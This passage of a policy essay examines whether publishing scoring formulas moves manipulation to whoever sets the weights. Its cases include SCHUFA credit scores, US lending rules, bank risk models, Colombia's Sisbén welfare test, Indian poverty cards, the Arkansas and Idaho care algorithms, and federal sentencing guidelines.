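When SCHUFA's new score came out, about a quarter of the companies that had bought industry scores were using it. By SCHUFA's count, they included only eight of its hundred largest customers, and it expected 25 by the end of 2026. SCHUFA was therefore only partly right when it told consumers that they and companies would now see the same score and that they could talk to a bank adviser "on an equal footing." Companies had been able to use the new score since April 2025, but BIIA reports that SCHUFA put off the tool that explains it to consumers until 2026, when it expected enough companies to have switched. The old scores remain on sale until the end of 2028, partly because banks usually have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they change. Until then, a customer may add up her twelve items and then apply to a bank that uses a different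 score.

On September 30, 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also sells scores that the reform was not meant to replace (summarized in Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). Since the summer of 2025, SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score, which they request about 300 times a week. Some large customers can get additional data from a pool of 40 characteristics. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a German trade commentary, adds that the mortgage score uses different characteristics and weights from the public one, and that more special models are to follow. The additional data from the pool include how many loans a person has and how much they owe on loans and leases.

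SCHUFA denies that it broke a promise. It says it never announced that there would be only one score, and that the new score replaces only the six industry scores. That is a fair reply about the number of scores, but it is less convincing on the claim about equal footing, because mortgage applicants could reasonably have thought that claim covered mortgages.

IT Finanzmagazin criticizes the way SCHUFA handled the matter but defends the existence of separate models. It argues that a bank would have a much bigger problem than transparency if it judged a 500,000-euro mortgage the same way as a 5,000-euro consumer loan. The mortgage runs for decades and is secured by a house, so different facts matter. That is a good reason to have a second score, but SCHUFA could still publish the mortgage score's points in the same form as the general score's. Gaming is hardly an obstacle, because a borrower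 can't easily fake the size of debts that her lenders have already reported.

The extra scores, whose formulas SCHUFA has not published, are weak evidence that transparency moves manipulation to whoever sets the weights. SCHUFA was selling different scores to different industries long before the reform, so the practice isn't a response to openness. The newer mortgage score came out a few months after companies could first use the twelve-item score and well before consumers could see it. That timing is consistent with two explanations. SCHUFA may have wanted to keep some of its judgment out of view, or it may have been developing products for different loans, as it always had. The mortgage score also affects far fewer people than the public one, with 300 requests a week, or about 15,600 a year.

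A stronger case for relocation would concern the lenders. Huertas warns that cutting 250 pieces of data to twelve may make the score less precise, and advises financial firms to consider whether they need other data or models of their own. If many firms use them, the published score will matter less, and decisions will depend more on models that applicants never see. It would be evidence of this if lenders that have switched to the new score increased their use of additional data more than those that haven't switched yet. The reports of September 2026 don't include such a comparison.

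Many banks already use the SCHUFA score as only one input. *The Schufa shadow database*, by the consultant Manfred Puckhaber on banking.vision, describes how a bank feeds the score, along with other facts, into its own rating model, which its supervisor has approved. Before the bank can switch to a new version of the score, it has to show that the new version separates good from bad risks among its own customers, typically better than the old one did. This generally requires at least five years of data. The bank then decides how much the score counts, so a consumer can know that her address earned her 94 points without knowing whether those points affected her loan.

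This testing depends on a database that consumers can't inspect. NDR and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in July 2026 that SCHUFA keeps records of loans, debts and insolvencies beyond the normal retention periods, so that companies can find out what the new score would have been on a past date. SCHUFA confirms this but does not itemize the records when people ask for a copy of their data. Hesse's data protection commissioner has been investigating since spring 2025. The consumer federation worries that lenders might be tempted to use the old records in real decisions. Puckhaber replies that no company would rely on outdated information when it has current information. That doesn't seem to settle the concern, because a lender could use both. A default that SCHUFA has had to delete from a person's current file may still help predict whether she will default again, which is why a lender might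 want to see it.

### Reasons without points in the United States

American consumers can see less of the formula but have a stronger right to be told why they were refused credit. FICO says that payment history makes up about 35 percent of its score, amounts owed 30 percent, length of credit history 15 percent, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10 percent each. It doesn't publish how many points a particular late payment takes off. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to tell her the specific main reasons or that she can ask for them. Telling her only that her score was too low isn't enough.

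The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The hypothetical lender's refused applicant, with 36 points, shows why the choice matters. The averages here are invented:

| | Payment record | Credit history | Time at address |
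|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 25 | 11 | 5 |
| Average of all applicants | 23 | 14 | 3 |

She falls furthest short on time at address under the first method, at 3 points below the average, and on credit history under the second, at 4 points below. Two honest lenders with identical scorecards could give her different main reasons. The commentary also lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining that hers was too short.

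Regulation B also has a test for how a lender arrived at its weights. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound," a scoring system must be based on data comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. It must be built to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts, and validated by accepted statistical methods. It must also be revalidated periodically and adjusted when it stops predicting well. Any other way of assessing applicants is "judgmental." If a committee chose weights of 3, 2 and 1 by intuition, its system would be judgmental even if it published every point.

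The difference matters most for age. A lender with an empirically derived system may use an applicant's age as a predictive item, as long as it doesn't count against people aged 62 or over. A lender with a judgmental system may consider age only to assess something else that bears on creditworthiness, such as how long an applicant's income is likely to last. American law therefore gives lenders a reason to fit weights to data, which rules out some arbitrary choices, but it doesn't determine which of several well-fitting sheets they use. Any of the four sheets in the earlier example could probably have passed this test, including the one that approved the fewest people under 30.

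A lender has more reason to look for alternatives if it can be liable for disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it falls much harder on a protected group, unless it serves a real business need that a less harmful rule couldn't meet as well. Regulation B long recognized the doctrine, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases lower priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from the regulation. Mortgage borrowers can also turn to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. Where the doctrine doesn't apply, a borrower who suspects that a lender chose its weights to exclude people like her has to prove that the lender meant to treat them differently, which is rarely evident from the finished weights.

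Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy a large share of American home loans, for years required lenders to use an old version of the FICO score. In July 2025 their regulator announced that lenders could instead use VantageScore 4.0, a rival that the three national credit bureaus own. Competition may lower prices and help people with little conventional credit history. But if lenders can choose a score for each loan, they can submit whichever one makes the borrower look safer, and the scores together would understate the risk even if both formulas were sound.

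### FICO and authorized users

In one American dispute, outsiders changed how a secret formula treated one kind of account. A credit card holder can add an "authorized user," often a spouse or child, who may use the card but doesn't have to pay the bill. The account then usually appears on the user's credit report too, and years of someone else's punctual payments can raise the user's score. By 2007 companies were selling strangers a place on the accounts of people with good records. FICO announced that its next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts.

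FICO's plan to stop counting authorized-user accounts would have ended the sale of places on them, but it would also have hurt people who had built their credit history on a husband's or wife's account. Regulation B requires lenders that consider credit history to take into account the accounts that spouses share, and a credit report doesn't reliably show whether an authorized user is a spouse. In 2008, after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission, FICO decided to count these accounts after all and said it had found a way to reduce the benefit of buying a place on one.

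The regulators' involvement was legitimate, and there was a good public reason for the result. Critics of the original plan could object to it knowing only that FICO intended to give authorized-user accounts no points, even if they didn't know how many points those accounts had been worth. They couldn't check the replacement, because FICO didn't publish how it would distinguish a spouse from a stranger who had paid to be added to the account. A method that relied on the length of the shared history, for example, could still have penalized recently married people.

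### When lenders manipulate their own scores

None of these cases shows the people who set the weights secretly rigging a score. The clearest evidence of manipulation in lending comes from inside banks, and in the first of two studies the people responsible had no control over the weights.

Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), studied about 240,000 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank. The bank had taken away its loan officers' discretion. The officers entered facts about the customer, a program calculated a rating, and the bank refused anyone whose rating missed the cut-off. But the bank paid the officers according to how much they lent and let them enter an application more than once.

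On the hypothetical lender's scorecard, an officer whose customer scored 38 could change her time at address from two years to four. That adds two points, enough for her to get the loan. The officer doesn't need to know the weights, because he can keep changing entries until the program accepts the application.

Some second entries are innocent, because customers remember things and officers mistype. Berg and colleagues therefore looked at where the extra entries occurred. Officers made more of them for applications that first scored just on the wrong side of the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off, the extra entries moved with it. Honest corrections should not cluster so closely around the cut-off, although an officer might check a near miss more carefully than a hopeless case. But loans with more entries also defaulted more often, which is hard to explain if the officers were only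 making the data more accurate.

This counts against the premise that a fixed formula takes freedom away from the people who apply it. The bank's officers could no longer make the decision, but they still controlled the facts entered into the formula, much like the prison employee who filled in Glenn Rodríguez's form. Publishing the weights would hardly have changed what the officers did. A more direct remedy would have been to record every entry and have someone who isn't paid by volume review the changes.

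In the second study, banks controlled the model. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) examines loans to German companies after 2007, when new rules let banks use their own risk models to calculate their required capital. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses, and banks generally prefer to hold less of it. If a regulator requires capital equal to 8 percent of a loan's risk-weighted value, a 1-million-euro loan with a risk weight of 100 percent ties up 80,000 euros. If the bank's model lowers the risk weight to 50 percent, the loan ties up only 40,000 euros, so the bank gains when its model makes a borrower look safe.

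The banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, so Behn and colleagues could compare loans for which a bank's own model set the capital requirement with loans at the same bank that were still under the old fixed rules. For the loans under the new system, banks predicted default rates about 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower than the actual rates. Their predictions for the other loans showed no such bias. The understatement was greater at banks that stood to gain more from it.

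Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans whose risk they understated to the regulator, so their staff apparently knew that these borrowers were riskier. This suggests that the models' optimism wasn't an honest mistake. The banks' conduct comes very close to manipulation in the strict sense. The models' stated purpose was to measure risk, but the banks used them to reduce their capital without telling the supervisor.

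This is the strongest evidence from lending that people who want a particular result will manipulate the model. It doesn't show that transparency moved the manipulation there. The models were internal and complicated, and banks had a motive to manipulate them because the rules let banks' own estimates set their capital requirements. Secrecy wasn't the whole problem either, because supervisors had examined and approved the models before the banks could use them. A supervisor who knows every weight may still be unable to tell an optimistic estimate from an honest one until enough borrowers have defaulted, and by then the bank has already made the loans with too little capital behind them.

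## Welfare eligibility scores and the officials who apply them

Welfare agencies often cannot check what a street vendor or a farm laborer earns. Many governments therefore use a proxy means test, a scoring system that estimates a household's poverty from facts an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the type of floor, the number of rooms and the adults' schooling. Colombia's National Planning Department (DNP, 2024) contrasts this with systems in countries such as Australia and Canada, which use records of income and wealth, and with hybrid systems, which verify some facts and estimate the rest.

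The test makes mistakes even when everyone is honest, because a family with a good floor can still be destitute. It also relies on people who have no say over the weights, including interviewers, data clerks and the mayors they work for. Some of the best evidence of how such people use a formula comes from Colombia.

### Colombia's points table

Colombia introduced its test, Sisbén, in 1994. Municipal staff went door to door in poorer neighborhoods, and families elsewhere could ask for an interview. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software that calculated the scores. Each municipality decided when to hold the interviews and processed the answers.

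Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied how local politicians used the system, and their web appendix reproduces the full points table. The family below is invented, but the points are real:

| Part of the score | The family's answers | Points | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and work | Main earner finished primary school and works at a small firm without social security; household members over 11 average six years of schooling | 9.58 | 30.59 |
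| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, three basic appliances | 17.35 | 24.44 |
| Household and income | Two working adults and three children in three rooms; income per head is 0.3 of the minimum wage | 5.65 | 27.61 |
| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to the sewer, garbage collection | 17.36 | 17.36 |
| Total | | 49.94 | 100 |

The family misses the cut-off by just under 3 points. More than a third of its score comes from utilities, which depend largely on where it lives. DNP may have given utilities this much weight deliberately, because it designed the score to measure long-term living conditions rather than temporary losses of income. But this makes it harder for poor families in neighborhoods with good services to qualify.

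Anyone with the table can see how to make this family eligible. If the interviewer writes "dirt" instead of "cement" for the floor, the score drops by 3.70 points to 46.24. Falsely placing the family in the lowest income bracket lowers the score by only 2.18 points, which leaves it above the cutoff. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families borrowing one another's children for the interview. This family would need to borrow three young children, which would lower its income, rooms and workers per person enough to bring the score down to 46.79.

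### Interviews before elections and a jump at 47

Camacho and Conover studied the interview answers and scores of about 18 million people in Colombian towns and cities, roughly 40 percent of the country's population, collected between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, municipalities held unusually many interviews around mayoral elections, especially in 1997. Many people then believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, so a mayor could win goodwill by sending interviewers. Camacho and Conover call this behavior strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

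Sometime after July 1997, DNP explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation, which it also gave out as a pamphlet. It didn't release the formula to the general public. From 1998 on, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. The pre-election bursts of interviews disappeared.

Several innocent explanations don't account for the sharp drop at a score of 47. Camacho and Conover scored the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, so the formula doesn't create one by itself. A recession in 1999 may have made more people poor, but the scores they calculated from national household surveys in 1997 and 2003 were spread smoothly across that threshold. They also found no sign that municipalities had moved on to poorer neighborhoods, which would have lowered scores generally without producing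 a sharp drop at exactly 47.

Camacho and Conover then recalculated each score from the family's recorded answers. Most of the scores matched, which suggests that whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. But four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced. Another municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods, but their records all showed the same schooling, earnings, possessions and score of 31, and the same supervisor had approved them all. In total, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to their neighbors'. Of these, 97 percent fell below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993.

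A municipal employee had to type that year's minimum wage into the software, which used it to judge each family's income. In 720 municipalities, some scores differed from the correct ones because of this income item. If a clerk entered a minimum wage 25 percent too high, the invented family's income would fall from 0.3 to 0.24 of the minimum wage and its score would fall by 1.34 points, as would the scores of other families with the same income per head. Entering a wrong minimum wage was the closest municipal staff could come to changing the formula itself. Camacho and Conover can't tell how many of the wrong entries were deliberate.

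The link with elections makes a political motive more likely. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been close. The average winning margin was about 18 percent of the vote, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. A margin one standard deviation smaller went with a jump about 0.18 standard deviations larger. This effect is modest, but Camacho and Conover found it only in the six months before an election, not in the preceding six months or in the same months of the previous year. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another office later.

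In a 2010 draft, Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that officials and others changed the scores of about three million people between 1994 and 2003, in a country of about 40 million. That equaled a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

Some of those three million people probably needed the help. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 lived on about $49 a month per head, compared with $36 for those scoring 25 or less and $682 for those scoring above 75. The cut-off therefore separated some poor families from others who were nearly as poor. Camacho and Conover accept that lowering the scores of people in need could have done good. But a mayor who lowers scores to win votes has little reason to choose the neediest families, and the extra benefits still have to be funded.

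### What the officials manipulated

The relocation claim's fourth premise is that people who want a particular result will work on the weights or the inputs. Colombia supports the part about inputs. DNP set the weights, and nothing in the study suggests that it chose them to favor anyone. The cheating happened in town halls, where staff controlled the answers and the mayor stood to gain from the result. The case therefore supports the claim that explaining a formula to people who supply its inputs and benefit from its results is dangerous. It doesn't show manipulation moving to whoever sets the weights.

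It is less certain how much of the damage came from explaining the formula. By the late 1990s, families were also learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which made a low score a more valuable favor. Camacho and Conover's account relies on both changes, and their timing makes them hard to separate. Municipal staff also had the software before 1997 and could presumably have tried different answers until they got the score they wanted. Loan officers at the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied did this without ever seeing the weights. The pamphlet would have saved officials this trial and error, which matters when someone wants to change thousands of scores.

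Sisbén is also weak evidence against publishing a formula to everyone. Wider publication might have encouraged more families to hide their possessions, as households in Indonesia hid their televisions. But it would also have let families check their own records, and let local newspapers question why a whole district was recorded as having dirt floors. The study offers a little support for this second possibility. In municipalities with more community organizations or more newspaper readers, the jump at 47 was slightly smaller, by about 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation of either measure. These municipalities may differ in other ways, however, and only the officials there had the formula.

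### Predicted income and a secret formula

Colombia's government responded by keeping the formula secret in the second version of Sisbén, which started in 2003 with a new questionnaire. It also restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. These rules may have made cheating harder for mayors, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the second version too.

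The government launched the fourth version with the *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document from CONPES, its council for economic and social policy. *Experimenting with Poverty* (Lopez 2020), a study for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, describes the reasoning behind it. Measured poverty had fallen since 2011, but the share of registered people scoring below 50, the level DNP treated as poverty, had risen. DNP concluded that the score was failing because it measured living standards and took too little account of people's capacity to earn. It added questions about earnings and spending, and began to predict each person's income. It also replaced the single score with four lettered groups, from A to D.

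This was a change of target, and choosing a target gives someone more power over the result than adjusting a weight. A family with a solid house and no steady work may look better off on a measure of living standards than on a measure of income, while a family with steady work and a poor house may look worse off. Lopez sees the change as an attempt to reduce how many people could claim benefits. DNP's reason, that the old score no longer tracked poverty, could also be true. The government announced the new target and defended it in a public document, so by the test used earlier this was a policy choice rather than manipulation. But outsiders can't see whether the weights that put the target into practice fit its announced purpose.

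Under the third version, each program, rather than DNP, set its own cut-off. Families in Action, which made cash payments to poor families, set its cut-off at about 30 points, even though DNP counted anyone below 50 as poor. A family with 40 points was therefore poor by DNP's standard but ineligible for the program. Publishing DNP's formula wouldn't have explained why the program excluded that family.

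DNP also planned to check people's answers against at least 34 public and private databases, covering health, pensions, taxes, property and debts. In an early check, it marked 653,000 records as "under verification" because the people seemed to have high incomes or to be dead. A 2017 decree listed nine grounds for marking a record this way, the last being any other inconsistency DNP considered relevant. Once a record is marked, the municipality decides whether to remove the person or request a new interview. Discretion did move toward the center, but through the checks rather than the weights.

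One of the databases belongs to the credit bureau Datacrédito. In 2018 its owner, Experian, agreed to give DNP access to a product that estimates a person's income, along with records of loans, credit cards and phone contracts. Experian accepted no liability for the quality of the data. A mistake in a credit file could cast doubt on someone's claim to a welfare payment, and that person would have to find out which of dozens of databases contained the mistake.

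When Karisma asked which variables predicted income and what studies supported them, DNP refused to answer. It argued that disclosure could lead people to change their recorded information fraudulently and so endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country." Lopez replies that people then cannot understand or challenge how the state scores them, and says the state has started using a system meant to find the poor to look for liars. Fundación Karisma adds in a guide that the checks treat poor people as suspected cheats. It also notes that the Constitutional Court has recognized that the system's rules have trouble capturing the structural vulnerability of some groups. After receiving a submission from Karisma and Privacy International, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty urged Colombia not to let the classification exclude people automatically.

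The danger of fraud is real, and DNP has better evidence for it than most agencies that cite gaming as a reason for secrecy. But the database checks weaken its argument. If DNP can see a worker's wages in pension records, she gains little by learning how much wages count. Secrecy helps more with facts that no database holds, and there are many of these because 47 percent of the country's workers had informal jobs, according to official figures that Lopez cites. That might justify hiding some weights for a while. It doesn't explain why DNP also withheld the studies behind its choice of variables, or why people shouldn't see the formulas of versions it no longer uses. The first version's table, for example, is now public and can no longer help anyone cheat.

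### Colombia's position in 2026

Secrecy has since become harder to justify under Colombian law. In February 2025, the Constitutional Court ruled in *Sentencia T-067/25* that public bodies had violated a citizen's right to information by refusing to release the source code of CoronApp, the government's pandemic app. A public body that withholds information must show that release would cause a present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The court accepted that a meaningful explanation may sometimes be better than full source code. It also said that maximum disclosure should guide public bodies that use automated decision systems.

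The case wasn't about Sisbén, and the court didn't order DNP to release its formula. But DNP's broad warning about economic stability probably wouldn't meet the court's standard by itself. DNP would have to show what someone could do with each piece of information, and it could cite the manipulation of the 1990s as a specific example. On September 30, 2025, the inspector general and the ombudsman issued *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025) to carry out one of the court's orders. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, this directive requires public bodies to publish information about the algorithmic systems they use. If someone asks for source code, they must supply either the code or an explanation of it, so an agency can comply without giving anyone the weights.

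Meanwhile, the government is replacing the score with a Universal Income Registry, in a two-year transition that began on July 1, 2026. *¿Adiós al Sisbén?* (García Blandón, 2026) describes the registry as relying on actual incomes and administrative records. It combines data from 47 public bodies, according to *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal* (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026), while Sisbén remains as a way to collect information. By September, more than 119,000 households in the department of Antioquia had a new classification, and *Más de 119.000 hogares de Antioquia tienen nueva clasificación del Sisbén* (Yepes Vidal, 2026) reports an adjustment period that will last until July 2027.

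A mayor's staff will find it harder to fake a pension record than to claim falsely that a home has a dirt floor, so the registry should reduce the kind of cheating that Camacho and Conover found. Families will depend more on records they didn't create and may never have seen. Exclusion is already a concern under the existing system, and in December 2026 Amnesty International published a study of Sisbén and the barriers to social protection. *Sisbén* (Rodríguez Rincón, 2026) reports that the study examines why a pension program for older people and a cash program fail to reach many people who could receive them, and what part the algorithm plays.

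### Bribes and complicated rules

Colombian officials traded low scores for votes, but officials can also sell eligibility for cash. *Targeting with Agents* (Niehaus, Atanassova, Bertrand and colleagues, 2013) examines how a government should design a proxy means test if the officials who apply it take bribes. The setting is India, where a "Below Poverty Line" card gives a household access to subsidized food and other benefits.

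Niehaus and colleagues show that basing eligibility on more facts can backfire. Every extra fact makes it harder for an inspector to establish whether an official followed the rule, so the official risks less by breaking it. The usual advice is still to include more facts, because they predict poverty better.

Suppose that a simple rule based on land ownership would classify 800 of 1,000 households correctly, and that a rule with ten items would classify 900 correctly. Anyone in the village can say who owns land, so officials dare to break the simple rule in only 2 percent of cases. They break the complicated one in 20 percent. If they do this equally often whether the rule is right or wrong about a household, the results are:

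simple rule: 800 × 0.98 + 200 × 0.02 = 788 correct

complicated rule: 900 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.20 = 740 correct

The complicated rule would work better if officials always followed it, but it works worse as they apply it in the village. With these figures, it would do better than the simpler rule only if officials broke it in fewer than about 14 percent of cases.

The Indian data fit part of this account. Households further from eligibility paid larger bribes and were less likely to get a card, so the rule still had some effect. But officials broke it so often that the cards went to the poor much less reliably than the rule required. Niehaus and colleagues tested conditions that must hold for the trade-off to exist. They didn't compare a simple rule with a complicated one in the field, so a government can't use the study to determine how many items are too many.

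Their argument gives a reason to prefer simple scores regardless of whether applicants understand them. It also depends on publication, since villagers can't report a violation of a rule they don't know. Sisbén's first table had 14 items with weights to four decimal places. Without the table, a neighbor could have seen that a household's floor was cement rather than dirt, but she wouldn't have known that the floor affected its score.

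### Home care in Arkansas

In Colombia and India, officials bent a rule that someone else had written. In two American cases, the rule itself did the harm.

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people with washing, dressing and eating at home. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and used their own judgment to recommend a number of hours. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced that judgment with an algorithm. Nurses still asked the questions, but software used the answers to sort each person into a group, which determined the hours. Many people lost much of their care even though their health had not improved. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

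Researchers in interRAI, an international network, had designed the grouping method, and the state chose to use it to set hours. A software company turned it into code. The formula was a long series of branching conditions rather than a sum of points. Researchers had described the method in academic work, but it wasn't public in any useful sense, and the nurses couldn't tell people why their hours had changed. Patients found out more only after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The litigation revealed that the software mishandled some medical conditions, including diabetes and cerebral palsy.

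The state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, was decided on how the department had adopted the rule. A trial judge blocked the algorithm in early 2017, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. This reasoning is close to Talbert's argument about quiet changes to government algorithms. In 2018 the judge struck down the rule permanently. The ruling left open whether the hours were adequate, so the department could have adopted the same algorithm again after proper notice. Instead, in 2019 it moved to a different assessment and to standards that allot time for each care task. Patients can dispute those standards more easily because they know how long it takes to help them with a task such as getting out of bed.

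### Care budgets in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid program gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. In 2011 many of them learned that their budgets would fall, sometimes steeply, and the notices didn't explain why. The Department of Health and Welfare had calculated the new amounts with its own tool, which used weights fitted to past records. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked to see the formula, the department said it was a trade secret.

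Idaho's formula turned out to be simple enough for a spreadsheet, but it was secret, much like Sisbén's second version. Unlike Sisbén, Idaho had no history of fraud to excuse the secrecy. Preventing gaming would also have been a weak excuse, because a person's need for care is hard to fake during an assessment.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court first stopped the cuts and made the department disclose how the tool worked. Experts were then able to examine the weights and the records behind them, and found that the department had discarded a large share of its past cases because of errors and gaps and fitted the weights to the rest. In 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. It required the department to correct the tool, test it regularly and give people a fairer way to appeal.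 Under a settlement the court approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method and to involve the people who depend on it.

If Idaho had printed its weights on every notice, a participant could have redone the sum and found no error. The mistakes were in the data used to set the weights, so the experts needed the department's records as well as its formula to find them.

Officials in both states had a budget to protect, which is a possible motive for manipulation, and both tools reduced what many people received. But neither ruling depended on a finding that officials had secretly picked numbers to save money, and carelessness would explain the missing conditions in Arkansas and the bad records in Idaho. Neither state had published its formula before the lawsuits, so transparency can't have moved power to the people who set the weights. They gained that power when the states replaced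 individual judgment or changed how they set budgets, and they kept it as long as nobody outside could examine their work.

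## Sentencing guidelines and risk scores

American federal judges have used a published points system since 1987. Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines that would reduce unjustified differences between sentences for similar crimes. The Congressional Research Service, in *Drug Offenses* (2003), calls the guidelines "essentially a scorecard system." Anyone could read them from the start, whereas patients in Arkansas and Idaho had to go to court to see how their care formulas worked.

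A judge calculates an offense level and a criminal history category. The offense level, which runs from 1 to 43, starts from a base that depends on the crime, and the judge adds or subtracts levels for listed facts, such as possessing a gun. Points for earlier sentences put the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. A table with 258 cells gives a sentencing range in months for each combination of level and category.

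### One drug case

Suppose a man pleads guilty to dealing 300 grams of crack cocaine, and the police found a gun with the drugs. He has served two earlier sentences, of 18 months and 90 days, neither for drugs or violence. The first adds 3 criminal history points and the second 2, which puts him in Category III. The table below applies the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Offenses Involving Drugs and Narco-Terrorism* (2025) and its *Sentencing Table* (2025) to his case and to two others that differ only in the drug or its weight.

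| | 270 g of crack | 300 g of crack | 300 g of powder cocaine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base level for the drug | 28 | 30 | 20 |
| Gun | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Guilty plea | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Final offense level | 27 | 29 | 19 |
| Range in Category III, in months | 87–108 | 108–135 | 37–46 |
| Mandatory minimum, in months | 60 | 120 | None |
| Range the judge starts from | 87–108 | 120–135 | 37–46 |

The extra 30 grams of crack raise the bottom of his range by 33 months, 21 of which come from the guidelines. The other 12 come from a mandatory minimum that Congress set by statute and that overrides the guidelines. Judges may ignore the minimum for some less serious offenders, but the gun probably rules that out here. Otherwise only the prosecutor can make a lower sentence possible, by telling the judge that the man helped to investigate or prosecute someone else. The prosecutor also has to request one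 of the three levels taken off for the man's guilty plea.

The sums are easy, but the weights in the table don't determine which facts to count, so people can disagree. The Congressional Research Service describes the case of a man named Hill, who was indicted for possessing 20.8 grams of crack. The trial judge added 75.4 grams from an earlier indictment that the government had been unable to pursue successfully, because "relevant conduct" counts even without a conviction. That raised Hill's base level from 28 to 32. An appeals court disagreed because it thought the incidents were too far apart in time to belong to one pattern.

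### From binding rules to advice

Until 2005 judges had to sentence within the range except in limited circumstances. That year the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that this requirement violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found and no defendant had admitted. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range, but they can choose a different sentence if they explain why. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026), they chose a different sentence in about 33 percent of the 61,678 cases sentenced in fiscal year 2024.

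*Booker* therefore gave judges back some of the freedom the guidelines had taken. Mandatory minimums still applied, so the man with 300 grams would face at least ten years.

In November 2025 the Commission cut the procedure from three steps to two by dropping a separate stage for most formal "departures" from the range. Judges can still consider the same facts when they decide whether to vary the sentence. The Commission also made the drug rules more lenient toward couriers, lookouts and others with minor roles. Suppose a courier with no criminal record carried enough drugs for a base level of 38 and qualifies for the largest role reduction. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2007 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* lowered the base to 34 and subtracted another 4 for the role, for a range of 97 to 121 months. The 2025 rules lower the base to 30 before the same reduction, for a range of 63 to 78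 months. A mandatory minimum could cancel much of that difference.

The amendments that the Commission adopted in April 2026, effective November 1, are mostly routine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) checked how often judges used the 298 special factors in its chapter on offenses and deleted 26 that they seldom or never applied. It also raised the dollar thresholds for economic crimes, which it had last adjusted in 2015. In *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, Resch (2026) gives the example of a $100,000 fraud, which used to add eight levels and now adds six. Inflation had been making the thresholds harsher for eleven years without any change to the published numbers, so a reader who watched only for changes to the weights would have missed it.

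### A weight that everyone could see

Crack is made from powder cocaine, but 300 grams of crack puts the man in the example ten levels higher than the same weight of powder would. That difference goes back to the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress passed within months of the basketball player Len Bias's death from cocaine. Under the act, 5 grams of crack triggered the same five-year minimum as 500 grams of powder, and 50 grams the same ten-year minimum as 5 kilograms. Congress settled on this 100-to-1 ratio after the Reagan administration had proposed 20 to 1 and a House bill had used 50 to 1, and no one had fitted any of these numbers to data on harm.

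Congress had set only two thresholds for each drug, but the Commission extended the ratio to the rest of its table. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Offenses Involving Drugs* (1989) therefore lists 35 grams of crack beside 3.5 kilograms of powder. When a case involves several drugs, the guidelines convert them into equivalent amounts of marijuana. Hill's 52.9 grams of powder counted as 10.58 kilograms of marijuana, and his 20.8 grams of crack counted as 416 kilograms.

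The Commission soon turned against the ratio. In 1995 it voted to treat crack and powder alike in the guidelines, but Congress passed a law rejecting the change, the first time it had blocked one of the Commission's amendments. The Commission recommended a ratio of about 5 to 1 in 1997 and one of no more than 20 to 1 in 2002, but Congress acted on neither proposal. In 2007 the Commission used its own authority to lower the guideline levels for crack by two. A month later the Supreme Court ruled in *Kimbrough v. United States* that judges could give a lower sentence because they disagreed with the ratio. Neither change affected the mandatory minimums.

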